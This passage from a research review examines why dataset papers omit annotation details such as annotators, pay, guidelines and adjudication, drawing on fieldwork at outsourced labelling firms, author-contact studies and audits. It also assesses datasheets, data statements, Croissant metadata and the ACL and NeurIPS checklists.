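Kunilovskaya and colleagues reject that assumption, citing research in which annotators' backgrounds and attitudes affected their labels. The assumption is safer for some tasks than others. For example, two people with opposite politics will probably agree on whether a photograph shows a bicycle.

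The best direct evidence that people take labels for granted comes from an annotation company in Sofia, Bulgaria. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes a project there to label faces for a local computer-vision company. For each face, annotators had to choose a sex, one of four age bands and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or African American. The list had no Middle Eastern category, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East. The annotators still found the task easy, and the project manager said nobody had asked him about it. When the researchers asked how he could tell whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said everything was clear.

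People rarely write down a rule that seems obvious to them. If the client had published this dataset, it could easily have become another face database with unexplained race labels.

The company's founder said that inconsistent labels came mostly from annotators interpreting the task differently, and she valued meetings that brought everyone to the same understanding. If such meetings work, the annotators' backgrounds matter less and the instructions and meetings matter more. An author who regards annotators as interchangeable therefore has a particularly good reason to publish the instructions.

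Engdahl's *Agreements 'in the wild'* describes a related process in a group of company and university researchers who built a vision benchmark of daily activities. The dataset became stable through shared standards, including those for annotation, and through agreements people reached along the way. Readers of a finished benchmark usually see the categories but not the negotiations behind them.

Sampling choices can seem neutral too. The C4 team removed web pages that contained words from a public list of obscene terms. A team member told Orr and Crawford that they had used the list unchanged because editing it would have meant adding their own beliefs. But using it unchanged was also a choice, and the filter removed a disproportionate amount of text by and for minority groups, including health information for LGBTQI+ people. Someone who regards a default setting as neutral may not realise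 that using it is a choice they could report.

In *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, Smits and Wevers (2021) make the stronger claim that datasets gain an influence of their own because the subjective choices of their makers and the long hours of crowdworkers stay out of sight. Their evidence comes from texts and does not show that any author hid these things on purpose.

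### When another company does the labelling

The Sofia company was one of two where Miceli and colleagues did fieldwork in 2019. The other was in Buenos Aires. They conducted 24 interviews in all, including some with managers of larger annotation companies and with staff of a Berlin company that buys labelled images. In both places, the client normally supplied the categories and settled any doubts. A reviewer in Buenos Aires described how a question moved up the hierarchy:

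1. The annotator asks a reviewer.
2. The reviewer asks the team leader.
3. The team leader asks the quality-assurance department.
4. If that department cannot answer either, someone asks the client, who has the final say.

Annotators sent questions up this chain more often than they discussed them with one another. Managers at all the annotation companies in the study defined quality, in slightly different words, as doing what the client expects. Nobody recorded who had made each decision or by what criteria, so even a client who wanted to publish the adjudication procedure would have had trouble reconstructing it.

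A client can influence the categories even when it doesn't specify them. In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked a team to count and classify the vehicles in film from a petrol station, using categories the team chose. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether ambulances needed a separate category. Its quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, each annotator counted only one kind of vehicle. The analyst worried that this left no way to check accuracy, but doubted the client would pay for a second count. Without one, a paper on this dataset would have had no figure for agreement between annotators to report.

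Outsourcing may also help explain why authors leave out annotators' pay. Annotators in Buenos Aires earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, while freelancers in Sofia earned a fee for each picture or label. A client who pays the company for finished work may not know either rate. The client also may not know who did the labelling, since some annotation companies pass part of a large project on to others. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study based on observation at two annotation centres, reports that a large project could involve up to 1,500 annotators in dozens of teams.

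*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* reports similar problems from more recent interviews, held between October 2024 and April 2025 with 20 experts on automated driving in Europe. The experts described few quality checks and patchy records of how annotators had reached their decisions. A car maker's requirements could change or lose details as they passed from one supplier to the next. Several experts said that annotators often did not know what the data was for. This evidence is second-hand, because none of the 20 was working as an annotator, but Miceli and colleagues found something similar in Sofia. Annotators there who worked on a project about damaged cars did not know where the pictures came from or exactly what the client was building.

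Teams that label data themselves can also lose track of decisions. An expert at a car maker said that such teams may explain the details in meetings and never write them down. Outsourcing to a company does not explain every omission in published papers either, because authors who post tasks on Mechanical Turk usually write the instructions and set the price themselves. The companies in these studies also work largely for commercial clients, and many of those clients' datasets probably never appear in a paper.

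Miceli and others later proposed a remedy that they call reflexive documentation. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, base the proposal on fieldwork at two data-processing companies and 34 interviews. They want the record to cover the working relations, routines and differences in power that shaped the data, as well as the data itself. The 2020 study gives examples of questions such a record should answer:

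- Whose product do the labels serve?
- Whose reasoning is behind the categories?
- Who settled disagreements?
- Who decided whether a label was correct?

For the fictional forum dataset, the answers would take a few lines. In a commercial project, several organisations would have to supply them. The 2020 study therefore argues that clients should share responsibility for the record and keep the instructions, the reasons for choosing a labelling platform, and the procedure for resolving unclear cases. But clients would then have to pay to record decisions that some of them prefer to keep secret.

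### Lost records

Some authors could not supply the missing details even if they wanted to. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) wanted to repeat experiments in which people had judged the output of language software, such as summaries or dialogue. Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers they found from 2018 to 2022 contained enough public information to repeat the experiment, so they wrote to the papers' authors.

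| Stage | Papers | Share of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable papers | 116 | 100% |
| The author replied | 45 | 39% |
| The author sent enough information for closer study | 20 | 17% |
| The researchers eventually had every detail they needed | 15 | 13% |

Of the 25 papers that dropped out after an author replied, 16 dropped out because the author could not send the material the judges had seen. The correspondence stalled for another eight, and one experiment was too different from the rest. Authors were most often unable to help because they had left the job, usually a graduate student position, and nobody had kept the files. All of the papers were less than five years old.

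Even helpful authors had gaps in their records. After several rounds of questions, the researchers sometimes still could not find out how many people took part, what instructions they received or whether they had to be native speakers.

The other 71 authors never answered. In the blog post *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, Reiter (2023), one of the researchers, interprets this as refusal and suspects that many authors regard a paper mainly as an addition to their CV. He also asked *TACL*, a leading journal in the field, about corrections and learned that it had corrected experimental results once between 2013 and 2022. Both facts fit the idea that authors get little credit for looking after published work. But some of the silent authors may have changed jobs and never seen the message.

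The study is about evaluations rather than datasets, and dataset makers may keep better files because they expect other people to use their data. Still, Chang and colleagues could not obtain the labelling instructions for three of the best-known vision datasets.

Lost information can explain why a paper omits these details only if it was lost before the authors wrote the paper. This may happen when people settle doubtful cases in meetings or an annotation company keeps no record of its decisions. Losing files after publication only explains why nobody can fill in the details later.

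### Reasons to withhold details

Some authors still have the information but choose not to publish it or are not allowed to. The evidence varies by reason.

**Commercial confidentiality** is a well-documented reason. The client in the damaged-car project asked Miceli and colleagues not to reveal its labels and detailed instructions, which it considered a strategic advantage. Some authors whom Belz and colleagues contacted worked for companies and could not help "for business reasons". Orr and Crawford found that people in the private sector were generally reluctant to be interviewed, so their study probably understates the importance of secrecy.

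**Legal exposure** is a documented reason for withholding data, but less clearly a reason for leaving out descriptions of it. Company lawyers told some dataset makers to publish links to images instead of the images themselves. A former Google employee said that the company did not let the C4 team publish the dataset, but did let it publish instructions for rebuilding it from public sources. Without that restriction, outsiders might not have had the instructions. A lawyer could plausibly also advise authors to be vague about where their data came from, for example if they had ignored the terms of a licence, but none of the people quoted in these studies describes such advice.

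**Annotators' privacy** is a reasonable concern and may explain some omissions, but this is conjecture. If two students in a small laboratory labelled a dataset, their ages and genders could be enough to identify them, and their political views would be more sensitive. But no interviewee mentioned an author who withheld annotators' backgrounds for this reason. The organisers of the 2019 hate-speech competition cited privacy law to protect the people who wrote the tweets, not the annotators. Privacy is also a poor reason to omit details that identify nobody, such as the instructions or the number of annotators.

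### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same paper, but each leads to at least one prediction that the others do not obviously share.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data work earns little credit | Papers report more when the dataset is their main contribution | No direct test |
| Annotators seem interchangeable | Papers omit annotators' backgrounds, except for subjective tasks, but report instructions and agreement | Indirect tests, with mixed results |
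| Another company did the labelling | Authors who hired annotators directly report more than those who used a company | No test |
| The records are lost | Authors who are willing to help cannot, especially with older papers | Confirmed for human evaluations, but not compared by age |
| Authors withhold details | Company authors omit more than university authors, and decline to share details they still have | Some refusals documented; no comparison |

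The audits contain some evidence on whether authors regard annotators as interchangeable. Authors seem to disclose more about annotators in hate-speech papers, where the task is openly subjective, than in vision papers. This is what the explanation predicts, although the age of the vision datasets may account for part of the difference.

Authors also leave out details that they would want to report if they believed annotators were interchangeable. Nearly half of the tweet papers with new labels gave no information about the instructions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that authors often leave out agreement figures and adjudication too. An author with that belief would want to report these, because high agreement is the obvious way to support it.

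The evidence on credit is less direct. Among the tweet papers, those published by the Association for Computational Linguistics reported far more than those published by IEEE. The association's reviewers may have given more credit for data work, or they may have asked more questions or allowed longer papers. The 2021 vision audit recorded whether each publication's main contribution was a method, but did not report whether the other publications described their annotators more fully.

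Meta's paper on *SAM 3* shows that company authors do not always disclose less than other authors. But a company may be much less open about labelling that it considers routine or a trade secret.

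## Do datasheets, checklists and metadata rules close the gap?

Documentation rules have not closed the gap, although papers report more than they used to. The best evidence comes from language processing, where researchers made their labelling guidelines available for 20% of labelling tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 40% in papers from 2022 to 2025. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the rules, because reporting was already getting better when the main checklist arrived.

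### What the templates cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, dataset makers answer questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and upkeep. The paper advises them to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

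*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a similar document for language data, called a data statement. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present the third version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It has 17 parts, including one on how the makers selected the texts and one on the annotators.

Croissant is a file format that stores facts about a dataset in named fields, which search engines and other software can read. *Croissant* (2024) defines several fields on collection and labelling. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes the extension that contains these fields. The consortium MLCommons published version 1.1 of the format in January 2026 (*Croissant Format Specification*, 2026).

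| | Datasheet | Data statement (2024 version) | Croissant with the responsible-AI fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The larger set, the sampling strategy, how well the sample represents the set, the dates | Topics, keywords and other filters, with the reason for each | The collection process and its dates |
| Annotators | Who took part in collecting the data, and their pay | Number, training, age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages | Platform, labels per item, demographics |
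| Labelling instructions | No separate question | A short summary and a pointer to the full guide | The instructions given to annotators |
| Form | Written answers | Written answers | Fields that software can read |

The choice of template would matter for the fictional forum dataset. Its makers could complete a datasheet by saying that they had searched one forum and drawn a random sample, without listing their 25 search words. A data statement would require them to list the words and explain why they chose them. The datasheet, however, has an explicit question about pay.

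McMillan-Major and Bender also tell dataset makers to write down what they do not know. If makers did this, auditors could distinguish details that nobody recorded from details that the makers left out.

More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing data and models, have Croissant metadata, according to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. Hugging Face can work out a dataset's structure from its files and fill in those fields automatically, but someone has to supply the information about how people labelled it, so the total doesn't show how many datasets document their labelling.

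### What conferences and the law require

The most specific new rule comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dataset submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets Track already needed a Croissant file. In May, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now also include responsible-AI metadata. Authors can fill in the fields with an online editor and check the file with a validator. Submissions without the metadata will be flagged during review, but the announcement does not mention automatic rejection.

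The NeurIPS hosting guidelines call for "core and minimal" metadata, so authors do not have to complete every field. Whether they must describe their annotators depends on which fields count as minimal. The rule also covers only one track of the conference, so it does not apply to vision datasets presented elsewhere.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022, adapted from one NeurIPS had used the year before. Authors use it to state whether their paper includes the instructions given to annotators and describes the annotators' recruitment, pay and basic demographic characteristics. Such requests can go unheeded, as happened with MICCAI's guideline for medical imaging competitions.

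The law adds little for academic datasets. Jain and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act as one reason to document training data in a standard form. The act's data-governance rules apply to suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Suppliers must keep a technical file for the authorities that covers where the data came from, how they selected it and, where relevant, their labelling procedures, but they need not publish the file. The act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so it does not oblige academics to describe their annotators in a paper. The act entered into force in 2024, but its duties start at different times, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems.

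### An audit of 2,667 labelling tasks

*Who Annotates in NLP?* gives the broadest view of what authors report under these rules. Kunilovskaya and colleagues took papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main language-processing conferences and one journal, and searched their titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "manual annotation" and "crowdworker". They found 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained human labelling that they could analyse.

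They counted labelling tasks rather than papers, because one paper can describe several tasks in different detail. A task is a set-up in which annotators follow the same instructions on the same data. The 1,603 papers contained 2,667 tasks. About two in five tasks created a dataset or similar resource, and in about half, annotators judged a model's output.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and filled in 26 categories per task, for a total of €8,300. To check its work, 12 researchers coded 41 other papers containing 72 tasks. At least two of them read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

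| Comparison | Same answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher with another, before discussion | 79.2% | 0.585 |
| Model with the researchers' final answers | 79.9% | 0.606 |
| Model with individual researchers' first answers | 74.8% | 0.602 |

So the model did about as well as a human coder, though neither was especially reliable. The third row is a fairer comparison for the model than the first two, because the final answers contain fewer human mistakes and should be easier to match.

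The counts for pay are also more reliable than those for guidelines. Alpha between the model and the final answers was 0.78 for whether a paper gives an exact payment, but 0.43 for whether the guidelines are available. On guidelines, alpha between two researchers was even lower, at 0.33.

For each task, the team calculated a score:

reporting score = details reported / details applicable

Ten details, including recruitment, training and pay, apply to every task. Another six, such as crowdworker screening and adjudication, apply only where they are relevant and don't repeat other information. Five more, which cover personal characteristics such as age and political orientation, apply only to subjective topics. Suppose 19 details apply to a hate-speech task and the paper reports eight, none of them about personal characteristics. Its score is 8/19, or 0.42. A grammar paper reporting the same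 eight would score 8/14, or 0.57, because the five personal characteristics wouldn't count.

Some details were far more common than others:

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90% |
| Annotators' expertise | 87% |
| Number of items labelled | 86% |
| Labelling guidelines (available to readers) | 34% |
| Annotators' command of the language | 24% |
| Annotator training | 19% |

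The standard for counting an item as reported is lower than the high figures may suggest. Recruitment counts as reported if a paper mentions that the annotators were, for example, students or crowdworkers. The figure for expertise includes about 1,060 tasks, 40% of the 2,667, for which the model recorded only that no special knowledge was needed. Papers gave an exact payment for 28% of tasks and mentioned the annotators' political orientation for 15 tasks.

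Papers on subjective topics, which include hate speech, humour and political stance, scored no better overall than other papers. They were slightly more likely to report recruitment and the annotators' native language, and they reported training for 20% of tasks, against 18% elsewhere. Their scores were no better partly because the formula marks them down for omitting five rarely reported details, but doesn't do so for other papers. Some papers are also probably in the wrong group, because the model assigned topics poorly, with an alpha of only 0.29 against the researchers' final answers. Even so, most of these papers left out a good deal, although their authors had the strongest reason to describe their annotators.

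The purpose of the labelling made a clearer difference. Throughout the eight years, authors creating a dataset reported more than those asking people to evaluate a model. The overall percentages may therefore understate what dataset papers report. They may also be too high for language processing in general, because a search for words like "annotator" favours papers that emphasise their human labelling. In a random sample of 3,000 papers, some figures were higher and others lower, typically by about five percentage points where the difference was statistically significant.

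### Reporting before and after the 2022 checklist

A comparison of the four years before the ACL checklist with the four years from its introduction onwards shows clear progress on most details.

| Detail | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Guidelines available | 20% | 40% |
| Exact payment | 18% | 32% |
| Annotators' command of the language | 18% | 26% |
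| Annotator training | 13% | 21% |
| Annotators' gender | 1% | 8% |
| Number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
| Filtering or other checks after labelling | 28% | 24% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the checklist, because the mix of annotators also changed. The share of tasks that used crowdworkers fell from 47% to 25%, while the share with highly expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%. Groups that hire experts may see less need to filter the experts' answers, which could explain the last row.

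Reporting might also have improved without a checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that compares what happened after a change with a continuation of the earlier trend. The model has this form:

score = a + b × year + c × after + d × (year × after)

"After" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. If the count of years starts at 2022, b is the yearly rise before the checklist, c is any sudden jump when it arrived, and d is the change in the yearly rise. If scores had been rising by 0.04 a year and then rose by only 0.01 a year, d would be −0.03, although scores were still going up.

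Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, modestly in 2022, and then more slowly than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

The slower rise does not show that the checklist failed. The prediction extends a straight line through four yearly averages, and improvement may have slowed anyway once authors had made the easiest changes. Authors may also have responded early, since NeurIPS had introduced its own checklist in 2021, a year in which some kinds of study improved sharply. Without a comparison group of similar conferences that had no checklist, nobody can tell whether scores would otherwise have levelled off sooner or fallen.

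Scores levelled off even among the tasks that created datasets, so the slowdown was not simply due to a change in the mix of papers. After 2022, many more papers asked people to evaluate models, and such papers report less, which could have held down the average.

Papers at two of the association's conferences, ACL and NAACL, started with much lower scores than those at a third, EMNLP, but had nearly caught up by 2022. All three then stayed at a similar level. The checklist may have set a common standard and had more effect on the conferences that were behind, but most of the catching up happened before it was introduced.

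### Evidence from 2026 on metadata and benchmarks

With the Croissant fields, researchers can check many kinds of dataset against one list. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) did this in *CroissantMiner* for 602 papers on popular datasets of images, text, sound and other material. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search each paper for the contents of 30 fields, ten basic and 20 on responsible AI. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers checked the model's entries.

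On average, papers contained the information for 19 of the 30 fields. Over 99% gave basic facts such as the dataset's name and creator. In the 102 checked papers, 12% of the basic entries were empty, compared with 36% of those on responsible AI. More than 90% of papers covered the responsible AI fields on intended uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the dates of collection.

Authors therefore seem readier to discuss what a dataset is good for than to record how they made it. If so, a rule will help most where it covers the details they leave out. At least part of NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* covers a dataset's limits, such as tasks it was not designed for, and most papers already discuss limitations in some form.

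The CroissantMiner figures cover only the papers, so if a dataset's makers put the collection date on the dataset card but not in the paper, the field counted as empty. The figures also come from before the 2026 rule could have had much effect, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the rule.

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited dataset cards and code repositories as well as papers for 16 resources. Eleven were text benchmarks, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, and five were large collections of captioned images. Two people scored the documentation on six criteria, giving 0 if the information was absent, 1 if it was mentioned and 2 if outsiders could inspect it, for example in a data field or a published protocol.

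All 16 resources scored 2 for where their content came from. For information about annotators, nine scored 1 and seven scored 0. Any mention of annotators was enough for a 1, even a statement that no people had labelled the data. The image collections consist of pictures and text from the web, so some may have had no annotators to describe. The audit is small and includes no hate-speech datasets, but its results fit the pattern in the larger studies, in which authors name their sources much more reliably than they describe the people who made the judgements.

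This evidence concerns what authors write, and there is far less on how readers use it. A complete datasheet might lead a research group to choose another dataset, or the group might never open it. Documentation has clearly helped some specialists, including Wiegand and colleagues in their analysis of Waseem and Hovy's tweets. But these researchers were looking for faults, unlike most people who download a dataset.

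### Objections to documentation rules

Authors can fill in a form without much thought. Gebru and colleagues tried to prevent this by wording their questions so that "yes" or "no" would not be enough. They also tested the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the document.

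Automatic checks do not solve this problem. Vanschoren and colleagues' validator checks that a file is complete and correctly formatted, but a file can pass with vague or false answers. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. But it gives reviewers and later users a definite statement to question, which they do not have when a paper omits the information.

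A more practical objection is that documentation takes work. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet will always take time. In a survey that Arda and colleagues cite, 16% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track had trouble with their submissions, mainly because of hosting rules and Croissant files. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend starting the document before collection begins, because people who wait until publication may have forgotten the reasons for their decisions.

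Arda and colleagues have released a program that uses a language model to read a dataset paper and draft its Croissant metadata. The drafts still need checking, since volunteers marked an entry as at least partly wrong in 17% of their ratings. Gebru and colleagues oppose automation because answering a datasheet's questions should make dataset makers think about what they are doing. A program that works from the paper also cannot close the gap in reporting. If the paper does not mention how much the annotators earned, the program can only leave the field empty or fill it with a made-up figure.

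Fuller descriptions could also expose annotators. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend describing the group as a whole and, where it is small, giving ranges instead of exact figures. For the nine students in the forum project, "aged 19 to 24" would reveal little about any one of them, though a range offers less protection in a group of two. Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet can reveal an organisation's trade secrets or create legal risks.

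Another difficulty is that no single form suits every dataset. Gebru and colleagues expect people in different fields to adapt their questions, and some have. *Healthsheet* (2022), a version for medical data, adds questions on how many people labelled each case, who they were and how they were compensated. It also covers whether a label comes from a definite test, such as a biopsy, or from a substitute calculated from other records.

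But adapting a form can also remove the questions that matter most. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, is meant for experts describing datasets that other people made. It leaves out the questions on who collected the data, what they were paid and how the data was labelled, because outsiders would rarely know the answers. This was sensible for its purpose, and it shows why the original makers need to record these details. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a common standard may be necessary but will not be sufficient to deal with bias and unfairness. One workable compromise is to ask a short set of questions about every dataset and add more for particular subjects, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues did in their score.

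Finally, a dataset's makers can disclose many facts about it without explaining the values behind it. In the face-labelling project in Sofia, a complete form might have listed the ethnic categories, the number of annotators and their training without showing who chose those categories or why. Data statements partly address this problem, because they require makers to give a reason for each filter and to describe the people who wrote the guidelines as well as those who applied them. A maker can still give a reason as thin as "standard practice", and a reviewer would then have to decide whether to accept it.
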